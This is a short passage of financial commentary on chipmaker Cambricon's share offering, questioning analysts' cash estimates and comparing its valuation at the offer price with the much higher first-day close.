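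The analysts were less convincing about Cambricon's finances because they put its cash at less than 500 million yuan, leaving out 3.9 billion yuan in bank products. They reported that the company would need another 3.0 to 3.6 billion yuan for research over three years, on top of the proceeds, and suggested that it might return to investors after two years if its losses continued. With the bank products included, Cambricon could cover the research by its own estimates, but a delayed chip or a bad year for sales would use up most of what was left.

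These doubts mattered much more at the first-day close of 212.40 yuan than at the offer price of 64.39 yuan. The offer price valued the company at about 13 times the revenue forecast for 2023, so it could fall somewhat short of the forecast and still justify the price. The first-day close valued it at 42 times that revenue, which would have looked expensive even if the company met every forecast.
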